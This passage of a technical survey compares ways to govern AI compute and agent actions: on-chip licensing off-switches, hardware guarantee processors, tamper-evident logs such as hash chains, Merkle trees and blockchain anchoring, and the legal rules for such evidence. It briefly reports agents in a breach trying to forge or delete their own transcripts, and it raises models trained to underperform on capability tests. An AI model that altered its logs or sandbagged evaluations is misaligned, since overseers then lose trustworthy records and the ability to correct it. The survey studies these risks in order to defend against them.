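Nvidia has already tried to restrict what its customers do with their chips. In 2021, to keep cards available for gamers, it sold graphics cards that ran at about half speed when they detected mining for Ethereum, which then relied on miners' computation. Nvidia soon released a driver that accidentally removed the limit from some cards, and by May 2022 mining software could run on the restricted cards at full speed. Ordinary owners and programmers who stood to make money defeated the limiter without the resources of a state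 laboratory.

The comparison with Case B is imperfect. Nvidia's limiter had to detect one kind of work while leaving games unaffected, and it relied partly on replaceable software. A governor that licenses all computation doesn't need to distinguish between workloads. The episode is therefore better evidence against throttles that target particular workloads than against circuits that count every operation.

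### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes moving rule enforcement from firmware into thousands of small circuits spread across the chip. Each circuit, called a security block, controls a simple but necessary function, such as sending data left or right. If any block stays locked, the chip's calculations go wrong.

When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. A licence then passes through these steps:

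1. Each block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
2. The chip collects the nonces, and the data centre sends them to the authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs each nonce with its private key and returns the signatures as licences.
4. Each block checks its licence with a public key built into its circuit. If the licence is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
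5. Each operation that the block permits reduces its allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip until a new licence arrives.

An old licence fails because it was signed for a different nonce. Petrie estimates that after a million chips have been in use for five years, the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches any previously licensed one is about 1 in 10²⁵. The paper's inputs give a tenth as many earlier licences as it states, so the chance is even smaller.

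The authoriser cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in a shielded building, so the chip is instead designed to stop when its allowance runs out, but the authoriser cannot stop it any sooner. With licences that last a day, the chips in Case B could perform up to 8.6 × 10²³ more operations after a decision to stop them, or 8.6% of the cap. Shorter licences would reduce this overrun but make a network failure more likely to halt lawful work.

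A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. The licensing load would be substantial, though. If each chip had 1,000 blocks and each block needed two licences a day, the 10,000 chips in Case B would need 20 million licences a day, or about 231 a second.

Using many blocks protects mainly against physical tampering. Suppose each attempt to disable a block without damaging the chip had a 99.9% chance of success (an invented figure). If the attempts were independent, the chance of disabling all 10,000 would be about 1 in 22,000. But a stolen signing key or a design error shared by all the blocks could defeat them all at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several block designs, including some that use different cryptography or none.

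Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once designers add protection against electrical interference and information leaks through power use. Petrie's analysis of attacks is theoretical, and Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms of this kind. The design is meant mainly to stop a secret non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion. Stopping a state that openly tries to unlock its own chips, as could happen in Case B, is considered a harder goal.

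Another difficulty is that the blocks limit a chip's total use rather than the size of a training run. A data centre could lawfully train three models with 4 × 10²⁴ operations each, although the total exceeds 10²⁵. The authoriser would block lawful work if it stopped issuing licences at 10²⁵, but if it kept issuing them, it would need another way to establish that the three runs were separate.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

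*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that could track a training run across many chips. Each accelerator would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small computer that inspects the data and instructions going in and out. A group of accelerators could also share one guarantee processor. The processors would exchange signed messages and combine their counts of computation. The developer could then prove that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing how it was trained.

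In Case B, every guarantee processor in a run would add its count to a shared total. When the total reached 10²⁵, the processors would block the next step of training. They could also encrypt the partly trained model so that only other approved devices could load it. Moving the model to another data centre would then not reset the count. This would help with the problem of large runs spread over many sites, which Harack and colleagues raised.

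The guarantee processor runs programs, so only part of this design is fixed logic. Its protection comes from controlling the accelerator's connections and from the enclosure around both chips. If someone opens the enclosure, a circuit erases the secret keys and can also destroy the accelerator by blowing many microscopic fuses. This circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

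What the enclosure must do depends on what the treaty requires. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that visible evidence of tampering is enough if states only want to verify past use. To enforce a rule about future use, the enclosure must disable the chip before an attacker can remove the control. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic equipment. These devices protect cryptographic processors, and an enclosure for AI accelerators would also have to remove a great deal of heat.

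The guarantee processor could be too slow to check everything the accelerator does, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could repeat only part of the work. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, so checking one unit at a time would take roughly 1/192 of the chip's power. Such checks could miss rare cheating for some time but would probably catch cheating that continued throughout a long run.

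Progress has been slower than the proposal's supporters hoped. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) expected that a concerted effort could produce "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne describe an existing prototype that measures power use but is far from able to track and stop a large training run. They set a goal of being ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. Yet they estimate that, once manufacturers start work, chips with built-in controls would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in advanced AI development. Adding devices to existing accelerators would be faster but easier to undo.

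### What a circuit cannot judge

A circuit can compare numbers, count operations and verify signatures, but it cannot determine whether an action is harmful, because harm usually depends on facts outside the circuit. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI system that searches a computer program for security flaws. The computation may be the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

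Somebody therefore has to turn the concern into something the circuit can measure. In Case B, the concern is that a very large training run may produce a dangerous model, and the measurable substitute is a cap on operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) defends such caps as an indirect but objective measure. It also acknowledges that better training methods will make any fixed cap outdated, and recommends that experts revise it regularly. The circuit would apply each new cap accurately, but the experts would have to decide whether it was still a good indicator of danger.

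A more ambitious rule could stop training when a model scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues consider this possible in principle. But a developer might train the model to do badly on the test, and preventing this is an unsolved problem. Even hardware that enforced the rule perfectly would then let training continue when it should stop.

Ternary Logic has the same limitation, although its circuit diagram includes a step called "Moral/Evidentiary Assessment". A circuit can check whether a signature is valid or a record is out of date, but whether it holds an AI output depends on signals that software must supply, such as a model's confidence or an "ethical concern indicator". The fixed logic protects how a judgement is carried out, while the quality of the judgement still depends on whoever made it. If an attacker makes the software report high confidence in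 a fraudulent invoice, the circuit will release the payment as designed.

### How close the mechanisms are to use

Ansari reviewed proposals for governing AI hardware and grouped them into 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Some mechanisms appear more than once in the table because their simpler versions are closer to being ready for use.

| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
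|---|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records; recognising AI training at cooperative cloud providers; power monitoring; trade data | Physical inspection | Refusing cloud access; export controls; licences based on reporting |
| Near-term | Recognising AI training despite evasion; customer identity checks; software for locating chips; chip registries | Remote attestation with commercial enclaves | External limits on cluster size; controls on chipmaking supplies |
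| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip | Attesting training workloads; proof of training; flexible guarantees; attestation that resists states | Hardware off-switches; remote disablement; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | None | Joint cryptographic control of training runs | Networking limits built into chips; political acceptance of remote disablement |

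The mechanisms that are ready mostly rely on inspectors, companies and records. The circuits that would stop a run in Case B all need further research or are speculative. Ansari based the ratings on published work and used the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Secret government projects could be further along, but states could not base a treaty on a device their experts were not allowed to examine.

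### Slow corrections and older chips

New circuits take years to reach data centres. But if the limit is a number in each licence, the authoriser can change it when the next licence is due, perhaps within a day. Changing the rules in a guarantee processor's firmware might take longer. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could block its accelerator unless it receives an update every three months, though the states could shorten that interval.

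The public key in Petrie's off-switch is built into the circuit, where no update can change it. This prevents anyone from secretly replacing the key, but it also means the authoriser can't replace it if someone steals the matching private key. The thief could then issue valid licences for as long as the chips worked. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage, and requiring several parties to sign each licence.

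New controls also do nothing about chips already in use, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that this stock is growing quickly. Petrie cites a finding by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. If that rate continued and every new chip had a governor from today, chips without one would provide only about 6% of computing power after 40 months. That share is misleading for Case B, because the cap is fixed and 10,000 older chips would still be enough to break it, even if they had become useless for competing with the most advanced developers.

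States that can manufacture chips could also leave the agreement by making new ones without governors. In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, the agreement would be stable if a state that broke it had at most a 75% chance of winning the resulting race, participants saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without coordination, and they valued winning at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. At these thresholds, breaking the agreement is worth about as much as keeping it if losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, since 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 is about 1. The result depends on quick detection, so states would still need to monitor chip factories and search for undeclared data centres.

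### Trust in the factory and the keyholders

A hidden change made to chips at the factory could let one side avoid the cap or shut down its rivals' chips. Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing their circuits with the published design. If 1% of the chips were altered, inspectors would need to examine about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming they could recognise the alteration. The comparison would not reveal a flaw hidden in the published design itself.

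The guarantee processor is easier to audit than a whole accelerator because it can be small and open source. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority output. A single dishonest manufacturer could not then decide the result, although two working together could.

Whoever controls the licences gains power even if every chip works correctly. A state could withhold them during a trade dispute and damage another country's businesses or public services. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving anyone this power. Nuclear inspections are not a reassuring precedent, because the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot switch off a country's reactors remotely.

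Requiring several states to sign each licence reduces this danger but cannot remove it. If *k* of *n* states must sign, any *k* states can permit computation, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block it. If four of five must sign, two states could shut down everyone's chips by refusing. If only two must sign, blocking would take four states, but two could approve each other's forbidden runs. States could instead require many signatures to change the cap and let licences below it renew automatically, although somebody would still have to operate the renewal system.

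US legislators have pursued a more limited control, aimed mainly at smuggling. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would have required exported advanced chips to include a way to verify their location. A server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

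O'Gara and colleagues point out that location checks leave a chip's position uncertain when its connection is slow or indirect, which could cause trouble for lawful owners near a restricted country's border. If someone extracts the chip's signing key, another device can answer the check from a permitted place. A location check alone detects a smuggled chip, but to stop the chip from working, it has to be linked to a licence or another circuit that can withhold computation.

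Nvidia objects to building that kind of power into its products. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that kill switches and hidden access would create weaknesses that hackers and hostile states could exploit. The objection is strongest against a secret switch under one party's control. It applies less to Petrie's design, which would be public and has no remote "off" command, but an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys could still disable all the chips permanently. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, each of which would then need guarding against theft.

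Petrie and colleagues also offer a version of their design that can verify but not block. States might accept it sooner because it would give them no new power over each other's chips. In Case B, however, it could only detect a run that exceeded the cap.

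## What the records of each mechanism can prove

A device that only verifies is only as useful as its records. A gate that blocks needs records too, because someone may ask months later whether it worked. If an auditor asks the company in Case A to show that a person approved every payment above the limit in March, the company could have gigabytes of logs and still be unable to prove it.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of this difficulty. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends, and its policy requires an authorization server to issue each approval. The agent then emails a document to a press address. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed the email in the chat window, and the mail gateway's log shows that it went out, but the authorization server has no approval for it. If the server's log is complete, this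 one email proves that the agent broke the policy. To prove that the agent always followed the policy, the firm would need an approval for every email, plus evidence that no email is missing. If the firm had lost the server's log from that time, nobody could tell whether this email complied.

### Five questions about a record

Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, separates what a published hash of a record can prove from what it can't. It can show that the record existed by a certain time and has not changed since. It can't show that the logging program captured the real event, that an authorised component submitted the record, or that one event caused another. An auditor also needs to know whether the record contains enough to judge the decision, which makes five questions:

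| Question | What helps to answer it | How it could go wrong in Case A |
|---|---|---|
| Did the log capture every event? | A second record that somebody else keeps | A payment through an old portal never reaches the log |
| Has anyone altered the record? | A hash that somebody else holds | An administrator changes €80,000 to €8,000 |
| Is the order right? | Sequence numbers and links between records | An approval given after the payment appears before it |
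| Who made the record? | Signatures made with protected keys | A thief who has the gate's key signs a false approval |
| Does it hold enough to judge the decision? | The inputs, the rule version and the authority behind the action | The log shows an approved payment but no account number |

The gap in the last row appears in a draft internet standard for agent authorization that Zhao examined. The draft's minimum audit fields include the requested action but leave out details such as the recipient.

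Brömme proposes a design and does not test it, but the threat it addresses is real. According to investigators Brömme cites, agents in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face tried to forge, edit or delete parts of their own transcripts. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents would make such tampering easy because they keep a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite.

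### Records that go missing

Logs also lose events when nobody attacks them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured how many records disappear when several programs write to one log at the same time. With two writers, 9.66% of the records disappeared without warning, and with eight writers, 31.32% did. At the lower rate, Case A would lose about 1.7 million payment records a day. A company can avoid these losses by having one program write all the records, if that program can keep up.

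The harness that runs an agent may also write a misleading record. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 records of agent runs and found 33 that would mislead a reader, 27 of which had missing tool calls. All but two of the 33 came from one harness, SWE-agent, so the overall rate is weak evidence about other products. In another experiment, researchers falsified a test result before it reached the agent and its log. A separate record of the program's system calls exposed all 11 runs in which the falsification took effect and raised no false alarms in the 14 control runs.

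The only real remedy for events missing from a record is a second record, made at a point that every relevant action must pass through. The bank statement is such a record in Case A, but Case B has no equivalent of the bank.

When some records are missing, the rest can still narrow down what happened. Tallam asks that each record identify the records before and after it, so an auditor can tell a lost record from an action that never took place. In 1,000 simulated workflows, Tallam's program worked from incomplete sets of records and never ruled out an action that had occurred. A program that never ruled anything out would also pass that test, so the result matters only if the program narrows the possibilities enough to be useful.

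### Hash chains and the deletion test

In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash of the record before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*record*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

If someone changes payment 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored with payment 501. Removing payment 500 or swapping it with another causes the same mismatch.

Tallam ran 2,000 trials, each deleting one record at a random position. The hash chain alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions. In the other trials, the deleted record was the last one, so no later record contained its hash. Tallam then added an attestation of the chain's head, a statement of the latest hash that an auditor can compare with the log. This revealed all 2,000 deletions.

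The 88.2% detection rate depends mostly on the length of the test logs. If they were all the same length, a miss rate of 11.8% means they had eight or nine records each. In a log of a million records, a random deletion would hit the last one only once in a million trials. But a dishonest administrator who had just made a forbidden payment would deliberately delete the newest records, and the bare chain would then look intact every time. Attesting the head protects only the records up to the latest attestation, so the company has to repeat it often.

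An attacker who controls the whole log can also change an old record and recompute every hash after it. One prototype takes roughly 48 microseconds a record, so recomputing a million records at that speed would take less than a minute. Signatures on the records help unless the attacker also has the signing key. A chain is therefore good evidence only if somebody outside the attacker's reach holds one of its later hashes.

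### Merkle trees

A chain is also slow to check. To connect the first payment to the millionth hash, an auditor has to work through all the records in between. A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. A program hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, remains.

To prove that record 3 is in a tree of eight records, the company gives the auditor record 3, the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The auditor computes the root from these and compares it with the root received earlier. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a million records needs 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take 640 bytes. A proof for a full day of payments in Case A would need 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

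The auditor can check one payment this way without seeing any other supplier's invoices. But the proof shows only that the payment is in the tree. If the company left a payment out when it built the tree, it could still produce valid proofs for all the others.

### Anchoring and its exposure

To anchor a log, a company publishes the log's root hash on a blockchain. If anyone later changes a record, the recomputed root no longer matches the published one. A single 32-byte root can cover any number of records, so the cost depends on how often the company anchors the log.

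If the company in Case A anchors once a minute, up to 12,000 payment records are not yet anchored at any moment, and whoever controls the log can still rewrite them. Anchoring every second would cut this to 200 but cost 60 times as much. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that, under assumed fees, an anchor costs about 0.23 US cents on a rollup and $6.89 on Ethereum itself. One anchor a minute would cost about $3.30 a day on the rollup or $9,900 on Ethereum. Both are far less than the $40,000 a day it would cost to give each payment its own rollup transaction.

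An anchor proves only the latest time a record could have been made. An employee could write an approval on Friday, backdate it to Monday and anchor it on Friday evening. The anchor would show only that the approval existed by Friday evening. Brömme adds that the order of anchors on a chain may reflect fees and network delays, so the log needs its own sequence numbers.

Anchoring also exposes a company that keeps two versions of its log for different auditors. Each version can be consistent by itself, but only one will match the published root. The auditors must know in advance which blockchain account belongs to the company, or it could anchor each version from a different account. Somebody must also watch for late anchors, because a company that needs time to rewrite an embarrassing record may delay the next anchor.

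### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined these methods in a prototype called Agent Flight Recorder. For each action it records eight things:

- the tool call that the agent proposed
- the rules that evaluated it and their verdicts
- any human approval, with the prompt that the person saw
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the documents and other sources the agent had used
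- the versions of the software involved
- any other agent that had delegated the task

The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, which differs between providers, raises privacy concerns and may be off limits under a provider's contract. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead advises developers to log reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. In Case A, such a log might explain why an agent chose a strange account, but the explanation would be the model's own and could be wrong.

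The researchers added the protective layers one at a time and measured each version on 10,000 simulated actions:

| Version | Median time per record | 99th percentile | Bytes per record | Edits and deletions detected | Second versions of the log detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text log | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% |
| Structured fields | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 | 90% | 0% |
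| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 | 100% | 0% |
| With anchoring | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 | 100% | 100% |

The bare chain detected 90% of the tampering because the researchers altered ten positions in the log and it missed the last one. Tallam's 88.2% has the same cause. The slowest records in the full version come from preparing an anchor after every hundredth action, which a finished product could do in the background. At the median speed, Case A would keep the recorder busy about 1% of the time and produce 8.8 gigabytes of records a day.

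Structured fields also make incidents easier to investigate. In one simulated incident, searching a plain text log for the rule that had evaluated a harmful action returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while searching the structured records returned only the relevant one. Mature audit products would presumably do better than a plain text log. The experiment also didn't test signed digests or timestamping services, so it can't show whether a blockchain protects records better than they do.

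The design explicitly does not aim to record every action. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no record, and after an intruder takes over the machine, new records may be false. The researchers suggest, but have not built, a version that runs the tool gateway in an enclave, so that outsiders could use remote attestation to check that the gateway is the published program.

A complete log also creates a privacy problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that it can hold personal data, access tokens and whole tasks, which makes it a valuable target. Flight Recorder publishes only hashes and can encrypt each record with its own key, so a company could show an auditor three records out of a thousand. But if a court demands the key for a whole batch, every record in it becomes readable. If the company loses the records, the anchor still proves that some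 data existed, but not what it contained.

### No log, no action

An ordinary program often acts first and writes its log afterwards, so a power cut at the wrong moment leaves an action without a record. Goukassian, in *No Log = No Action*, proposes a rule for the Ternary Logic hardware that would prevent this. For every action *a*:

executed(*a*) → logged(*a*) beforehand

In Ternary Logic's *Technical Specification*, the system creates a log entry, converts it to a standard form, hashes it and adds the hash to a Merkle tree. The tree's new root serves as a key for the action, and a circuit releases the action only if the key matches the root in a protected register. Before the release, the device must also store the entry in memory that survives a power cut and read it back to check it.

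In Case A, the payment-signing circuit would work only with such a key. If the circuit has no faults and the bank accepts no other signature, every payment must have a record. But a record doesn't prove that the payment happened, because the power may fail after the device stores the entry and before it sends the payment. The log therefore needs a second entry, written once the outcome is known.

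The rule also does nothing to ensure that an entry is true, so the device would store a false delivery report as safely as a true one.

The rule's drawback is that a logging failure stops the system. Goukassian requires a halt if storage fails or fills up, if a hash doesn't match, or if the device that guards the keys stops responding. In Case A, a ten-minute fault would hold up 120,000 payments, and an attacker who could flood the log could cause such a fault deliberately. An override would need at least two people from independent organisations, physical presence at the machine and a separate recorder. These are sensible precautions, but during an override the guarantee depends on those people and that recorder. A halt would do less harm in Case B, since a developer can usually resume training from a saved copy.

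In normal operation the delay is small. Goukassian allows less than two milliseconds to store an entry. At two milliseconds each, one device could store 500 a second, so Case A would keep it busy 40% of the time.

### Ternary Logic's anchoring window

Outsiders can't rely on the stored entry until it is anchored, because it is still on the company's own device. *Constitutional Silicon*, a slide deck about the project, promises "cryptographic finality" within 300 to 500 milliseconds. Ternary Logic (2026) sets 500 milliseconds as the maximum delay and lists Bitcoin and Ethereum among the blockchains it could use.

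Neither chain is nearly that fast. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds and needs about 16 minutes for finality, while Bitcoin adds a block roughly every ten minutes. The project's documents also disagree with each other. Ternary Logic's *Constitutional Survivability* gives the 300 to 500 milliseconds together with 30-second batches and a wait for six blocks, and Goukassian puts anchoring at minutes to hours. The table shows how many payments in Case A would lack outside protection under each assumption:

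| Assumption | Longest wait | Payments exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The claimed maximum | 0.5 seconds | 100 |
| A 30-second batch and six Ethereum blocks | About 102 seconds | 20,400 |
| A 30-second batch and Ethereum finality | About 16.5 minutes | 198,000 |
| A 30-second batch and six Bitcoin blocks | About an hour | 726,000 |

A permissioned ledger could come closer to the claim, since the Fabric network described earlier averaged 166 to 489 milliseconds. But the ledger's members could agree to rewrite the record.

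According to the project's stress test, actions take effect before their records are anchored, and the system could keep working indefinitely with no anchors at all. One remedy would be to stop the gate when the oldest unanchored record passes a set age, perhaps 20 minutes with Ethereum. The company's payments would then also stop during any long blockchain outage.

### What each mechanism records and omits

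| Mechanism | What its records can show | What they omit | Who could falsify them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software check | The request, the facts used, the rule version and the decision | Actions that bypassed the check | An administrator of the log, unless someone else holds its hashes |
| Blockchain | The order of transactions and the contract's answer to each, including refusals | Events off the chain, and whether reports about them were true | Whoever supplies the outside facts, or enough of the chain's operators acting together |
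| Human review | Who approved what, when, and what the screen displayed | What the reviewer read, understood and intended | The reviewer, or anyone using the reviewer's account |
| Enclave | Which program started on a certified chip, and the decisions it signed | Inputs the operator withheld, and work done outside the enclave | Anyone with a stolen attestation key, or the manufacturer |
| Hardware logic | Counts, licences used and positions of switches | The purpose of the action, and all work on chips without the circuit | The designer, the factory, or someone able to alter the chip |

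A reviewer's reasons are the hardest of these omissions to fix. The company can require a written explanation, but a tired reviewer may type "checked, OK" 480 times a shift, and any explanation shows only what the reviewer chose to write. Zhao therefore treats the approver's understanding as something no record can establish. An auditor learns more by comparing the time each reviewer spent with the difficulty of the payment, or by examining the reviewers' results on test payments.

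For Case B, the serious omission from the records is work done on ungoverned chips. If a state had perfect counters on 99% of a million accelerators, someone could still use the other 10,000 to break the cap without leaving an entry in any log. Better counters would not reduce that gap. Inspectors would have to look for the missing chips through factory output, sales records, power use and site visits, and the strength of the whole record would depend on how well they searched.

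### What the law requires and accepts

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and let the provider and the user monitor the system. For remote biometric identification, the log must also include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. Other articles generally require companies to keep logs for at least six months. These duties take effect with the rest of the postponed high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest.

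Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the article does not require hash chains or a blockchain, so an ordinary log that an administrator can edit might well comply. Zhao complains that the Act also does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. Better records could still help a company after an accident. Brömme notes that providers must generally report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them, and an anchored log could support the company's account of when it knew.

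In US federal courts, whoever offers a log as evidence must first show that it is what they claim. Since 2017, Rules 902(13) and 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence have allowed a qualified person to do this with a written certificate instead of testifying. The certificate can state that a system produces accurate results, or that a copy matches the original, which experts usually check by comparing hashes. The other side can still dispute the certificate and argue that the log's contents are false.

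The rule against hearsay can also keep a reviewer's written reasons out of evidence, because it restricts the use of people's out-of-court statements to prove that what they said is true. Courts generally do not apply the rule to data that a machine generated without human input, such as a counter reading. The reasons may still be admissible as a business record if someone with knowledge wrote them at the time as a regular practice, unless the other side shows that they are untrustworthy. A company that asks reviewers for their reasons only after a fraud would struggle to meet the requirements of timing and regular practice.

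A 2024 amendment to the EU's regulation on electronic identification and trust services sets separate rules for electronic ledgers. A court may not reject a ledger as evidence merely because it is electronic or lacks official qualification. Records in a qualified ledger are also legally presumed to be unaltered and in the right chronological order, so a party that disputes this has to prove otherwise. To qualify, a ledger needs one or more officially supervised providers to create and manage it. A public chain such as Ethereum would have difficulty meeting this requirement, because anyone can become a validator. A company that wants the presumption may therefore have to choose a ledger with named operators, and it would still need other evidence that its log was complete and its entries were true.

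## How the ranking depends on the criteria

Each mechanism does well on some criteria and badly on others, so an overall ranking depends on which criteria its author chose and how much each one counts. *Ternary Logic as Constitutional Substrate* compares the project's own hardware with four alternatives. Its main entries are:

| Approach | Enforcement | Latency | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary Logic | Physical, irreversible | Under a microsecond to milliseconds | High |
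| Blockchain | Economic incentives | Seconds to minutes | Limited by consensus |
| Enclaves | Hardware isolation | Nanoseconds | High |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Cryptographic | Milliseconds | Medium |
| Pure software | Software only | Variable | High but vulnerable |

The table gives no overall score, but according to the text below it, Ternary Logic governs better than blockchains, enclaves or software. The latency and scalability columns do not support that ranking. On those two criteria alone, enclaves would rank first, since they are faster than Ternary Logic and scale equally well.

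None of the entries comes with a measurement. The project still lists making and testing a prototype chip among its immediate priorities, so nobody has measured the speed of the device in its own row.

The latency column also mixes different quantities. "Nanoseconds" could describe one small step inside an enclave, while "seconds to minutes" covers the whole process by which many computers agree. Elsewhere the same document allows Ternary Logic 50 to 500 milliseconds to verify a decision, which would make it about as fast as the Fabric network described earlier.

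Goukassian's *Universal Scalability of TL Under the NoS-NoW Structural Mandate* gives a third figure. Each decision would take at least 150 to 250 microseconds with a digital signature, and no new hardware could remove that delay. Goukassian therefore rules out Ternary Logic for executing high-frequency trades, a use for which the comparison also calls blockchains too slow. Goukassian also writes that it can run as software on ordinary computers. That version would belong in the table's last row. *Ternary Logic*, the project's own stress test, rates several central guarantees as completely unenforceable without the special hardware.

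The table has no row for human review, although the project relies on people to override holds. The main objection to enclaves is that they lack a third state between yes and no, which Ternary Logic has by definition. An ordinary policy engine that can return ASK also has three outcomes. The project chose both the criteria and the entries, though it may still be right about its design.

### Other published comparisons

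*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) compares its own enclave design with rules written into a model's instructions. Its table is more candid than Ternary Logic's, showing that the enclave design costs more and is harder to deploy, and that both approaches are equally vulnerable to actions that obey the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose. Sharma acknowledges having no latency data, so the figure of less than one millisecond is only a design goal. The table omits the obvious alternative, an ordinary policy engine, which also blocks actions before they run.

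Sharma illustrates the benefit of faster rule changes with an invented hospital example, in which AI systems make 500,000 recommendations an hour. If a corrected dosage rule takes 14 days to reach them, they make 168 million recommendations under the old rule. With Sharma's design, which refreshes the rules every minute, they make about 8,200. Sharma calls this an improvement of five orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 20,500, or a little over four orders of magnitude. The comparison also favors Sharma's design because the 14 days include committee approval and staff training, while the minute starts after somebody has approved the new rule. A policy engine that fetched its rules every minute would do about as well.

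*Closing the Authorization Gap*, an essay promoting another hardware design, rejects both human review and software guardrails. It argues that a sufficiently capable agent can subvert any purely software mechanism, but it does not distinguish between a check inside the agent's own process and one on a separate machine.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) uses a sounder method on a narrower question. It runs two kinds of software check on the same test cases, 1,054 from one collection and 400 from another. It also states that its timings leave out several steps, including the network, the model and the writing of evidence, so they are not comparable with the time for a complete payment.

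### The five mechanisms in one table

The next table combines figures from the earlier sections with a few new ones. M marks a measurement or an observed event, E an estimate or inference from evidence, and C a claim that no published measurement supports.

| Mechanism | Time to a binding answer | Load at 200 payments a second | Resistance | Time to correct a rule | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
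| Software check | 8.3 ms median, 23.1 ms at the 99th percentile (M) | 1.7 checkers busy (E) | An administrator can switch it off (E) | Immediate in one design (C) | Plain log reveals no edits, Merkle trees reveal all (M) |
| Blockchain | 166–489 ms on Fabric (M), about 16 minutes on Ethereum (E) | Fabric tested only to 50 a second (M) | No single operator can change the result (E) | Several days at Compound (M) | Anchoring reveals second versions of a log (M) |
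| Human review | 8–39 seconds in experiments (M) | 1,600–7,700 people busy (E) | Reviewers refused 14–76% of bad requests (M) | Up to one shift (E) | Who approved, but not what they understood (E) |
| Enclave | 10–11 ms (E), plus about 100 ms per attestation (M) | 2.1–2.3 checkers busy (E) | Broken with $50–$1,000 of equipment and physical access (M) | As for software, plus any new measurement (E) | Which program started, unless someone has stolen a key (E) |
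| Hardware logic | 150–250 µs (C) | One device 3–5% busy (E) | $500–$100,000 of equipment to break (C) | About a day for a licence, years for a circuit (E) | Counts and switch positions (C) |

The software times come from *Auditable Agents* (2026), which timed a gate over 1,000 consecutive calls, including the network trip and the policy evaluation. These times are a better basis for comparison than Tallam's timings in microseconds, which cover only the core of a policy engine. The gate also blocked all 48 attacks the researchers selected.

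*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) found that safety checks and model responses took 25–38% longer inside an enclave. The table adds that percentage to the software gate's 8.3 milliseconds, but the workloads differ, so the result is a guess. The paper compares the $0.192 hourly rent for its enclave machine with $0.0104 for an ordinary one, but the machines differ greatly in size. Sharma's figure of 10–20% extra for equivalent computing power is a more useful guide to the price.

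The times in the table come from different machines and tasks, so small differences between them mean little. Human review, which takes seconds, is clearly slower than methods that take milliseconds, but a method that takes 8.3 milliseconds may not be faster than one that takes 11. Hardware logic has the shortest time, but the evidence for that time is the weakest in the table.

To fill some of these gaps, *Mandato* (2026) proposes measuring the delay its gate adds, the share of calls that still reach the log when parts of the system fail, and how long people take to confirm an action. It also proposes counting how often reviewers abandon a request, which matters because a table of response times leaves out unanswered requests.

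### Dominance and minimum requirements

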